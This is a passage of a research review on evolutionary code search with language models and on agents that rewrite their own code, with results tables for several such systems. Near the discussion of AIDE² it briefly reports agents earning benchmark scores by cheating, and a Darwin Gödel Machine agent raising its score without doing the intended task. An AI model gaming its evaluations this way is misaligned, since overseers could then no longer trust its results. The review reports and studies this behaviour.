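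Random operators also settle into a long-run distribution, but that distribution can be so broad that a chain keeps finding new forms. Convergence to a prior therefore reduces diversity only if the prior favours a few forms. *Mutation Without Variation* would then show that the model's prior was narrow under most of the instructions.

Other researchers have applied the idea to language models, with reservations. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses it in reverse, running chains of answers to infer a model's prior. The paper warns that neural networks aren't true Bayesian learners and can gradually forget improbable events when trained repeatedly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats models that train on their own output as generations of learners, but presents this as a structural similarity, not a mathematical equivalence.

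There are further reasons to doubt that the theory describes program editing:

- **The task is different.** A learner tries to recover the previous speaker's language, while the prompt tells an editing model to change the program. After hearing a speaker of language A, a learner in this theory is at least as likely to choose A as it would have been without hearing anything. It would not keep switching back and forth, so the two-step cycles need another explanation. They may arise because the instruction forces a change and the model strongly favours one alternative.
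- **The starting point should stop mattering.** The theory predicts that chains with the same model and instruction will end up among the same programs wherever they start. Counting the forms within each chain doesn't test this. A chain with 1.7 skeletons has mostly stayed where it began, which could reflect cautious editing instead of a pull toward favoured code.
- **Learners may not sample.** If learners always choose the most probable language, they exaggerate their prior. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, a slight preference had the same long-run effect as a strong one. Language models usually sample, but their training and settings can make likely outputs more dominant.
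- **Selection changes the outcome.** The population result assumes equal fitness, and Griffiths and Kalish warn that differences in fitness could easily disrupt it. In most evolutionary systems, selection could carry programs away from the model's favourite forms or hold them there.

A direct test would compare the final programs of chains that started from very different programs. Heavy overlap among the final programs would support the idea of a shared attractor.

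### Similar behaviour from different code

An experiment with the game Core War shows how selection can change the outcome. In this 1984 game, programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer whose memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors take turns executing an instruction, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A DAT instruction kills any process that tries to execute it, so a warrior can attack by scattering DATs through memory. Warriors can also copy themselves to survive, scan for an enemy before attacking, or start extra processes that the enemy must also destroy.

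Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write and edit warriors. They began with fixed opponents, 294 warriors written by people:

| Method | Share of human-written warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One warrior, written in a single attempt | 1.7% on average |
| Eight attempts, counting a win by any of them | 22.1% |
| A separate search of 1,000 steps against each opponent | 89.1% |

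Warriors evolved in the searches beat or tied 96.3% of the opponents. These figures don't show that evolution is more efficient than independent attempts, because the searches produced up to 294,000 candidates and the independent attempts only eight. The evolved warriors were also specialists, and a single warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human-written ones on average.

The researchers then changed the opponents as the search went on. Each run began with one human-written warrior, and in every round the model evolved a new warrior to beat the winners of earlier rounds. This continual need to adapt resembles the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that species must keep evolving just to hold their place among competitors. The researchers did 96 runs from different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that they had not used as opponents in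 the search.

The winners could beat or tie with more of these unfamiliar warriors as the rounds went on. Their behaviour, measured as their scores against all 317, also became more alike across the runs, but their code stayed about as varied as before. The researchers measured the code's variety as the spread of its embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together.

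The convergence in behaviour was weak. It appeared only as an average over many runs, and at the observed rate it would take exponentially many rounds to complete. Kumar and colleagues compare the convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals, where selection for the same function produced similar organs by different genetic routes. Shared selection is a plausible cause in Core War too, because every run rewarded warriors for surviving and for eliminating others. But the experiment included no comparison with random mutation, so it can't show how much the language model contributed.

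The results for code do not necessarily contradict *Mutation Without Variation*, because the two experiments measured different things. Gurkan and colleagues counted the forms within one chain of edits, while Kumar and colleagues measured the spread among 96 separate runs. Those runs began with different warriors, and each search could reuse code from earlier winners, so part of the lasting variety may have come from the starting programs. The runs could therefore remain far apart even if the model made few structural changes in each one.

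Competition also had a different effect in Digital Red Queen than in Tierra, where parasites preserved variety among their hosts. Tierra's programs lived together, so a rare kind of host could benefit when parasites attacked the common ones. Digital Red Queen's lineages never interacted, and each had to produce a single warrior that could cope with many opponents.

Keeping a longer history of past opponents also reduced cycles in which warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If a new warrior has to beat only the latest winner, it can succeed with an old strategy that an earlier winner would have defeated. Increasing the history from one round to ten reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

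A program's code still partly predicted its performance. A linear model using only the code's embedding explained 44% to 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors a program could beat or tie, for warriors the model had not seen in training. This is surprising because a small change in code can reverse the outcome of a battle. Some of the accuracy may come from recognizing families of related warriors, but a predictor like this could still screen out weak candidates before the simulations, which take a lot of compute.

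### When narrowing helps

A population also becomes less diverse when it concentrates on good solutions, which can be what its designers want. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* examined this by running the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, two each in planning routes, writing prompts, finding equations that fit data, and designing rules for packing items into bins. Each model ran twice on each task, and each run produced 30 generations of 10 candidates, for a total of 72,000 candidates.

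A breakthrough here is a candidate that beats the best score so far. Models that produced frequent breakthroughs, most of them small, usually finished with the best solutions. The breakthrough rate explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's ability to solve the task without evolution. Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from the most similar earlier one, explained almost none of that variation.

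For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B were about equally good at planning a route through 60 cities without evolution. During the evolutionary search, Gemini's routes became more alike and kept improving, while Mistral kept producing very different routes, few of which were better.

Generations with more novel candidates were more likely to produce a breakthrough if their candidates were otherwise close together, but not if they were already widely scattered. This suggests that a search benefits from new ideas near solutions that already work.

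The breakthrough rate is a slightly circular predictor, because a run that keeps improving its best score will tend to end with a good one. The researchers therefore measured how often a child beat the parents in its prompt, and this also predicted the final score. Models that made larger changes did worse on average, but the difference disappeared after accounting for how often their children beat the parents. Large edits seem to have hurt mainly because they rarely improved on the parents.

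An experiment in which a second model wrote some of the offspring gave further support. The researchers chose a model that was about as good at the task but worse at improving existing solutions. Scores on route planning and bin packing fell steadily as the second model's share grew, and the effect on prompt writing was weaker. This shows that adding a second model to increase variety can make a search worse, but it doesn't prove that the model's weakness at improving solutions caused the drop, since the two models may have differed in other ways.

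The search also kept only the highest-scoring candidates and drew parents from the top fifth, so it soon discarded unusual solutions with low scores, even if later edits could have improved them. In Avida, one route to the function EQU went through a program whose fitness had just dropped by more than half. A run of 300 candidates with no protection for unusual solutions could easily miss a route like that.

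### Archives and starting programs

An archive can protect unusual programs from competition with the current leaders. MAP-Elites, the best-known method, keeps only the best program in each cell of a grid like OpenEvolve's. Some agents that rewrite their own code keep archives for similar reasons.

Digital Red Queen sorted warriors into a grid by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. To test whether this mattered, Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that every new warrior had to beat the best one so far. The searches then produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. This shows that preserving variety can raise the best score as well as the number of different programs.

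An archive's features have to distinguish programs that could lead to different solutions. Tanveer (2026) tested this in *LEVI* on two scheduling tasks, with three runs of each version. LEVI is an evolutionary system that first has a language model write several programs, instructing it to make each different from the ones before. It keeps even those that score badly, and sorts programs in its archive by features such as the number of loops.

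| Version of LEVI | Scheduling transactions | Scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Less informative features | 68.0 | 45.2 |
| No varied set of starting programs | 62.8 | 42.3 |

Starting with varied programs helped on both tasks. The choice of features for the archive mattered only in the cloud machines task, where several kinds of algorithm were competitive. In transaction scheduling, one kind of algorithm dominated regardless of the features used.

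LEVI also sends about a tenth of its requests to a larger model. In these requests, it shows the model good programs of several kinds and asks for a program of a new kind. On a third task, balancing work among processors, LEVI scored 63.9 with these requests and 57.2 without them. In the runs without them, the best programs all had the same structure. But in transaction scheduling, LEVI did slightly better without the larger model, scoring 67.4 instead of 64.7 on the same budget. Broad changes there used money that could have gone to small improvements.

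### Separate populations and different models

Dividing a population into islands stops one successful program from quickly replacing all the others. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms, keeps offspring on their parent's island. At intervals, copies of the best programs move to neighbouring islands, where they can introduce new code. No program can migrate twice, so that copies of one program don't spread to every island.

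Islands may still become alike if the same model edits the programs on all of them. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this by extending Digital Red Queen to four populations. After each round, every population sent its best warrior to the others, which used it as an opponent and added it to their archives if it filled an empty cell. All versions used about the same total number of model calls.

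| Models that wrote the edits | Share of grid cells filled |
|---|---|
| One model with one population | 63.0% |
| Four copies of one model, each with its own population | 59.0% |
| Four different models, each with its own population | 80.6% |

Using different models increased variety, but separation alone didn't. When GPT-5.2 worked with three other models, 45% of the warriors that its population received filled an empty cell, compared with 9% when it worked with copies of itself. We would expect this if each model tends to write different kinds of program, but the evidence comes from a few runs of one game. A model's winners also did better against human-written warriors when it worked with other models than with copies of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, with its winners beating or tying with 70% of the human-written warriors instead of 54%. For the other three models, the gain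 was smaller than the typical variation among the mixed runs.

These results are compatible with the finding in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that adding a second model lowered scores. That experiment deliberately added a weak improver to a single population and measured the best score. Donaghy and Rastogi gave each model a separate population and measured how many kinds of warrior the models found. A mixture of models can cover more possibilities and still take longer to perfect any one of them.

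How a system manages its islands also affects diversity. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) compared its own method with FunSearch, using ten islands for each. The new method measures how programs behave when they run, and its islands were more distinct from each other than FunSearch's. Measuring behaviour can reveal that two islands have reached the same solution with different code, which comparing the text might miss.

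### Filters and mixed operators

A system can also reject repeated proposals before testing them. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compares embeddings of the code and rejects a new program if its similarity to an existing one is above 0.95. In circle packing, this did much better than accepting every proposal. Adding a language model to judge whether programs were really new improved results only slightly more.

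A filter like this saves the time needed to test near-copies, but not the cost of generating them with the model. Its measure of novelty can also be wrong, because programs with similar code can behave differently. The filter could block the small improvements that made models successful in the 15-model study.

Another option is to choose parents that differ from each other. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) added this to several existing systems, and all of them improved. ReEvo, in which a language model reflects on earlier results before it writes new code, improved the most. Without the change, ReEvo tended to keep elaborating on a few successful programs.

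Random operators can supply changes that a language model rarely proposes. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of evolving descriptions of electronic circuits. One used only a language model, and the other mixed the model with ordinary mutation, crossover and pruning, which removes parts of a circuit. With 18,816 proposals each, the mixed version reached a median score of 0.689 and the model-only version reached 0.619. The worst mixed run beat the best model-only run. When both versions had the same number of model calls instead, the mixed version could make 131,072 proposals, because most of them didn't need the model, and its median score rose to 0.763.

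Random changes don't always help. In *EvoMO-SR*, which evolves formulas, alternating between the model's edits and random ones gave less accurate results than using the model alone on both datasets, possibly because the model's edits kept useful terms that the random operator often replaced. Neither this experiment nor the circuit experiment isolated the effect of diversity. The random operators in the circuit experiment may have helped by making many small adjustments with little compute, even if they didn't produce more varied circuits.

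Changing the prompt may take fewer resources than other ways of increasing variety. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running a chain of edits without selection before a search begins, to see whether a particular model and instruction keep producing new forms. A chain of 300 edits would take few resources compared with a long search, and no one would have to score the programs. But the check measures only how widely the model explores, so researchers would still need a short trial with selection to find out whether the new forms lead to better programs.

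## Agents that rewrite their own code

When a program edits its own code, one change can improve both the program and its ability to make later changes, so gains can compound. This doesn't happen when an outside language model makes the edits, because improving the program doesn't make the model a better editor. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of an agent's edits has a 10% chance of helping, and each helpful edit multiplies that chance by 1.1. After ten helpful edits, the chance is 26%, so the next one takes about four attempts on average instead of ten. Faults can compound in the same way. If an edit makes an agent's file editor unreliable, its descendants have to use that unreliable editor to repair it.

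An early system called the Self-Taught Optimizer improves other programs and then receives its own code as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), its average performance rose from round to round when it used GPT-4, but fell when it used weaker language models.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, released in May 2025, changes its code first and then tests the result.

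It starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that runs the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gives it two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or replaces whole files. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, each of which produced one new agent:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software developer.
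3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and promising children attempt more.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't need a minimum score, and the system never removes it.

Agents can edit their prompts, tools and workflow. The language model, the tests, o1's instructions, and the rules for choosing parents and managing the archive stay fixed.

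The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen if the weaker agent has none. Weak agents therefore always have some chance to reproduce.

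This rule also limits selection for reliable editing, because an agent's weight falls with each working child but not with broken ones. If two agents have the same score but one's edits work twice as often, a rough calculation suggests that the more reliable agent will eventually leave only about 1.4 ($\sqrt{2}$) times as many working children.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. Useful changes included viewing files by line, replacing specific passages, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, and its starting agent solved 68% of a 60-task SWE-bench sample before any self-editing.

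Some of the improvements also worked with other language models. When the researchers replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, solving 36.8% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the original agent.

### Removing self-editing or the archive

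Zhang and colleagues tested three altered versions of the system, each for the same number of iterations:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
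| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

When the original agent made all the edits, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the complete system, in which agents edit themselves. Around 60% of the improvement therefore didn't need self-editing. The rest could come from agents becoming better editors, and the complete system's larger share of working child agents supports this. Progress also slowed sooner when the editor was fixed.

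Without the archive, agents could still edit themselves but hardly improved. But this version also removed selection on the score, because each working child replaced its parent even if it scored lower. The version that always chose the best agent as the parent is a better test of whether weaker parents help. It scored about 10 points lower than the complete system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. In the complete system's SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two children that scored lower than their parents, and always choosing the top scorer could have ended that lineage early.

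These differences are less certain than they look. The researchers report repeated runs only for the complete system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so we don't know how much the other versions would have varied. The complete system also cost about $22,000 per SWE-bench run, while the versions without self-editing or the archive cost about $10,000 each. He's analysis of the logs, described earlier, could not clearly distinguish the average effect of self-edits from that of the original agent's edits. Self-editing may have helped partly by producing fewer broken child agents, which left more to choose from.

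### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's benchmark score as a guide to how well its descendants will do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this can favour the wrong parents, since an agent may be good at solving tasks but poor at improving itself. Their system judges each agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

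$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the whole clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by the whole clade}}$$

For example, suppose agent A solves six of ten tasks and its two children solve three each. A's clade has solved 12 of 30, or 40%. Agent B solves four of ten, but its children solve six and eight, so B's clade has solved 18 of 30, or 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B as a parent, although A itself has the higher score.

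To choose a parent, the system draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random, based on its results so far, and picks the highest draw. Clades with few results get a wider range of draws, so they still have a chance of being picked. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing weak children early.

To check whether this measure works better, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in completed searches. They then calculated how closely each system's guide to choosing parents correlated with that score. SICA, another self-editing coding agent, also relies on agents' own scores.

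| System | Guide to choosing parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.29 means that agents' own scores explained only about 8% of the variation in their best descendants' scores. The researchers left each agent and the branch containing its best descendant out of its clade score to avoid a circular comparison.

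The correlations could be weak even if solving and editing were the same ability, because an agent's score on a few dozen tasks is noisy. A clade score combines more tests, so it is less noisy. Related agents can also share the same best descendant, so each search contains fewer independent cases than agents. He found that higher-scoring parents tended to have higher-scoring children, which is compatible with these results because the best distant descendant is harder to predict than the average child.

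A system that evolves methods for training language models provides similar evidence. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) reports 21 rounds in which the search kept three parents. The highest-scoring parent produced the best descendant in 10 of those rounds, compared with about seven expected by chance. In one round, the lowest-scoring parent produced the best descendant.

Clade scores may also become less useful as lineages grow longer. *Beyond the Node* (2026) adapts the scores to designing problem-solving rules and gives distant descendants less weight, because repeated changes weaken their connection to the ancestor.

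### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine suits programming because the tests measure much the same skill that an agent needs to edit its own code. On other tasks, an agent could improve without getting better at changing its code. The fixed instructions to o1 were also written for coding agents.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also made the code that edits the agents editable. Each hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent performs the benchmark tasks, and the meta agent edits the code of both parts. The meta agent has access to earlier agents and their results, and chooses what to change. In the main experiments, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

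Hyperagents improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. The researchers then ran them on two other tasks at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks the agents hadn't seen during evolution.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
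| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions without self-editing or an archive, which is stronger evidence than the earlier single runs provided. But their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant. The main benefit was that people no longer had to adapt the improvement procedure to each task.

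The evolved meta agents had added ways to track results and keep notes. According to one note, accuracy in deciding whether to accept papers had fallen from 61% to 52% because the latest version accepted 94% of them. The next edit corrected for this. Passing these notes to later agents is an example of Lamarckian inheritance.

The researchers tested whether the editing skill was general by moving evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The original hyperagent had a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones gained 0.63. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for only the task agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when transferred. The evolved hyperagents therefore carried over mostly their ability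 to improve agents.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Correcting the format could reveal ability the language model already had, so much of the transferred skill may have been noticing and fixing basic failures.

The test of whether improvements compound was less successful. The researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations on the grading task. Runs that started with an evolved hyperagent improved faster at first, but they ended at 0.64, compared with 0.61 for runs that started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

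If agents get better at editing themselves over a few generations, that doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one quicker, and that testing may require more resources. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-editing will level off unless the range of edits an agent can reach keeps growing fast enough. This range could grow even if the language model stays the same, because new tools and workflows can make further changes possible.

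### Reruns and newer systems

Other groups have rerun these systems with newer models. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the starting agent and by the best agent from each search.

| Tasks and main models | Start | SICA | Darwin | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | – |
| Polyglot, Qwen3-Coder | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% | – |
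| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 68.3% | – | – | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, Qwen3.6-35B | 50.8% | – | – | 77.9% | 93.2% |

Wang and colleagues ran the first two comparisons, and Liu and colleagues ran the others. Every system improved on its starting agent, so the basic result has held up with other models. But none of these comparisons included a fixed editor, so they don't show how much self-editing contributed. Each sample had about 60 tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine led the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks in each. It had a clearer advantage in processor time, using less than half as much on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot for the same number of tests.

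The Mendel Gödel Machine (August 2026) gives the editing agent more evidence. The Darwin and Huxley systems usually base an edit on one failed task. The newer system can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, which may reveal a weakness common to both, or two lineages' attempts at the same task. If one lineage succeeded, the failing agent looks for a method it can adapt to its own code.

Without the comparisons across tasks, the Polyglot score dropped from 93.2% to 79.7%, and without those between lineages it dropped to 74.6%. The latter is slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though that system makes neither kind of comparison. Random variation between runs could easily explain a difference this small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs.

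Improvement on one benchmark may not carry over to another. After evolving on Polyglot, the Huxley agent solved 13.3% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, compared with 16.7% for its starting agent. The Mendel agent solved 26.7%.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a system in which one agent edits both itself and a second agent, which designs optimization programs. In a run of 100 steps, the best score rose from 0.877 to 0.920 at step 4, and then to 0.971 at step 63. Just before the second jump, the first agent had changed its own instructions to require a systematic review of earlier edits, and had told the second agent to try new types of design. Because these changes came together, the history doesn't show whether the self-edit caused the second jump.

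AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent, accepted seven rewrites in one run. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that on separate tasks, the share of attempts that earned their score by cheating fell from 55% to 32%, although the system had not selected for this directly. Self-editing can also increase cheating. In a separate run, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent raised its score without doing what the researchers wanted. It is unclear which of AIDE²'s changes improved its performance, and some may be useless leftovers.

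Other projects change different parts of the process. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI as improving the search strategy while leaving the coding agent unchanged. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle in which both the language model and the code around it change.

The extra computation may not always be worthwhile. *Dalek* cites an experiment in which, with the same budget, automatically evolving the code around a model did not consistently beat giving the model more computation for each task. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) studied agents that design other agents and found that the gains rarely justified the cost. Showing the designer the best earlier agents raised performance but made the new agents behave more alike.

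### How small the populations are

Lenski and colleagues' Avida populations held 3,600 programs at a time and tried about 12 million genotypes per run. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents, of which about 41 could still edit code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for when to add agents produces about 55 agents in a search with 800 tests and about 220 in one with 8,000. Liu and colleagues' comparisons allowed only 24 self-edits per run.

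A language model's edit can change more of a program than a random mutation does, so searches that use these edits can make progress with far fewer programs. But with so few programs, it is hard to tell which patterns are typical. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, many of the later improvements came from descendants of a single agent. Another run might not have produced that agent, or might have rarely chosen it as a parent.

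Testing more agents from the same run doesn't solve this problem, because they share ancestors. The Avida experiment shows why repeated runs matter. The function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. If the researchers had run only three, there would have been about a one-in-four chance that EQU evolved in all three or in none, which could have made it look either inevitable or impossible.

Noisy scores add to the uncertainty. If an agent solves 38% of tasks on average, its score on a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest score is therefore likely to be partly due to luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

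An archived agent also stays available as a parent, whereas an Avida program disappears when another replaces it. A lineage in an archive can therefore go unused for a long time without dying out. Findings from Avida about extinction, or about selection for robustness over thousands of generations, may not apply to a few dozen agents in a permanent archive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run cost $22,000 for 80 agents, or about $275 per agent. At that price, one generation of 3,600 agents, the size of Avida's population, would cost nearly $1 million, and 50 runs of the original size would cost $1.1 million. Liu and colleagues' runs took between 40 and 96 hours on eight data-centre processors, so repeating small searches many times may be more practical than building one population as large as Avida's.

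## Mathematical models of populations that design their descendants

Mathematical models can show what happens to self-editing populations over thousands of generations, which an experiment with a few dozen agents can't. The results apply only to populations that meet the models' assumptions. The simplest models of directed change come from research on human culture, because people often alter an idea before they pass it on.

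### Adaptation without variation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described a process called guided variation in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. People improve what they have learned from others, for instance by trial and error, and other people then copy the improved version. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, point out that guided variation works regardless of how much the members of a population differ. Selection needs differences, so it stops when all members are identical.

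Suppose every program in a population has the same trait value $z$, and each offspring moves a fraction $a$ of the way toward a target $H$. The selection term of the Price equation is zero because the trait does not vary, so selection alone would leave the mean unchanged. But the transmission term is $a(H-z)$. If $z$ starts at 10, $H$ is 100 and $a$ is 0.1, the mean rises to 19 in the next generation, then to 27.1, and reaches about 69 after ten generations.

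*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) compares the two processes in a simulation. Individuals had trait values between 0 and 100, starting near 10. With selection, some newcomers copied the highest value in the previous generation, and small random errors supplied new variation. With biased transformation, newcomers copied someone at random and then changed the value, usually upward. Both processes took the population to the top of the range. Selection was faster in larger populations, which contain more variation, but the speed of biased transformation did not depend on population size. If the same is true of programs, directed edits should have their greatest advantage over selection in small populations, such as those of self-editing agents.

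Directed changes can also move a population toward useless traits. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes guided variation, which raises fitness, from "convergent transformation", which favours certain forms whether or not they are useful. In a second simulation by Mesoudi, individuals tended to return to an appealing but useless trait, while selection favoured useful traits that took several steps to build. When both processes operated, useful traditions developed for a while and then reverted to the appealing trait. A language model's tendency to write familiar code could reverse the effects of selection in the same way.

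Mesoudi also gives a historical case in which random changes did better than deliberate ones. The sound holes of violins and their predecessors changed from circles to f-shapes between the 10th and 18th centuries. The changes were small enough that errors in craftsmanship could explain them, with makers copying the instruments that sounded best. Two 19th-century makers used scientific principles to design new shapes, but their violins had worse acoustics.

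### Chaitin's comparison of search and design

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wanted to know how much faster evolution would be if someone chose the mutations. His *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010) models each organism as a program that outputs a whole number, with larger numbers meaning higher fitness. A mutation is another program that takes the organism as input and outputs a new one, which replaces the original if it is fitter. A mutation that takes $n$ bits to write has probability $2^{-n}$, so shorter mutations are more likely, but even a short one can rewrite the whole organism.

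Let $BB(N)$ be the largest number that any program of up to $N$ bits can output. This function grows faster than any function that a program can compute, so organisms never run out of room to improve. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the number of mutations needed to reach a fitness of about $BB(N)$ is:

| Method | Mutations tried | When $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, which starts afresh each time | $2^N$ | About $10^{30}$ |
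| Random mutations that build on earlier gains | $N^2$ | 10,000 |
| Mutations in an order chosen by a designer | $N$ | 100 |

To get these rates, Chaitin considers organisms that contain a low estimate of Ω, the probability that a randomly generated program eventually stops. Anyone who knows the first $N$ bits of Ω can work out which programs of up to $N$ bits stop, and so find a number about as large as $BB(N)$. One family of mutations raises the estimate by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a mutation makes the estimate too high, the new organism runs forever and the mutation fails.

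Suppose Ω began 0.1011 in binary, which would put it between 0.6875 and 0.75. In slightly simplified form, the designer's first four tries would be:

1. Add 1/2, which gives 0.5 and succeeds.
2. Add 1/4, which gives 0.75 and fails.
3. Add 1/8, which gives 0.625 and succeeds.
4. Add 1/16, which gives 0.6875 and succeeds.

After four tries, four bits are correct. Random evolution produces the same mutations, but in no particular order. The mutation that adds $1/2^k$ turns up about once in every $k$ tries, because specifying $k$ takes only about $\log_2 k$ bits. Waiting for the first mutation, then the second, and so on up to the $N$th therefore takes about $1+2+\dots+N$ tries, or roughly $N^2/2$. Mutations that arrive in the wrong order do no harm. Exhaustive search takes far longer because it has to find all $N$ bits at once.

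The designer doesn't know Ω in advance, and its only advantage is that it tries the mutations in the right order. In this model, when $N$ is 100, inheriting earlier gains reduces the number of tries by a factor of about $10^{26}$, far more than the further factor of 100 that comes from design.

The model is highly idealised. It relies on two oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can always answer. One determines whether a mutation will ever finish running, and the other whether the new organism is fitter. There is only one organism at a time, so lineages never compete. Mutations can also be arbitrarily sophisticated programs. In earlier work, where mutations changed only a few neighbouring bits, Chaitin couldn't prove that random evolution would build on its gains at all. The 2010 paper also didn't prove that random evolution must be slower than design, since $N^2$ is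 only an upper limit on the time random evolution needs.

Chaitin described the work as at best a sketch of a possible theory. *Turing Machines and Evolution. A Critique of Gregory Chaitin’s Metabiology* (2017) rejects it as a model of natural selection because it oversimplifies biology and reduces organisms to their genes.

### Mutations that favour simple patterns

Chaitin's mutations are biased toward changes that a short program can make, not toward higher fitness. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution such as convergence rate*, tested a related bias that a real computer can approximate. They evolved tables of 0s and 1s, mostly eight by eight, toward a target table. Fitness depended on how many cells matched.

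At each step, the search drew tables that differed from the current one in a few cells, until it found one closer to the target. It gave up after 2,500 draws. An ordinary operator gave every candidate the same chance, while a biased operator favoured tables that short programs could produce. The targets in the following comparison represented networks of eight points, with a 1 wherever two points were connected. Each figure is the number of draws, averaged over 100 random starting tables, when a mutation could change up to two cells.

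| Target network | Equal chances | Bias toward simple tables |
|---|---|---|
| Every point connected to every other | 1,828 | 68 |
| Points connected in a grid | 1,799 | 820 |
| One central point connected to the rest | 1,812 | 1,027 |

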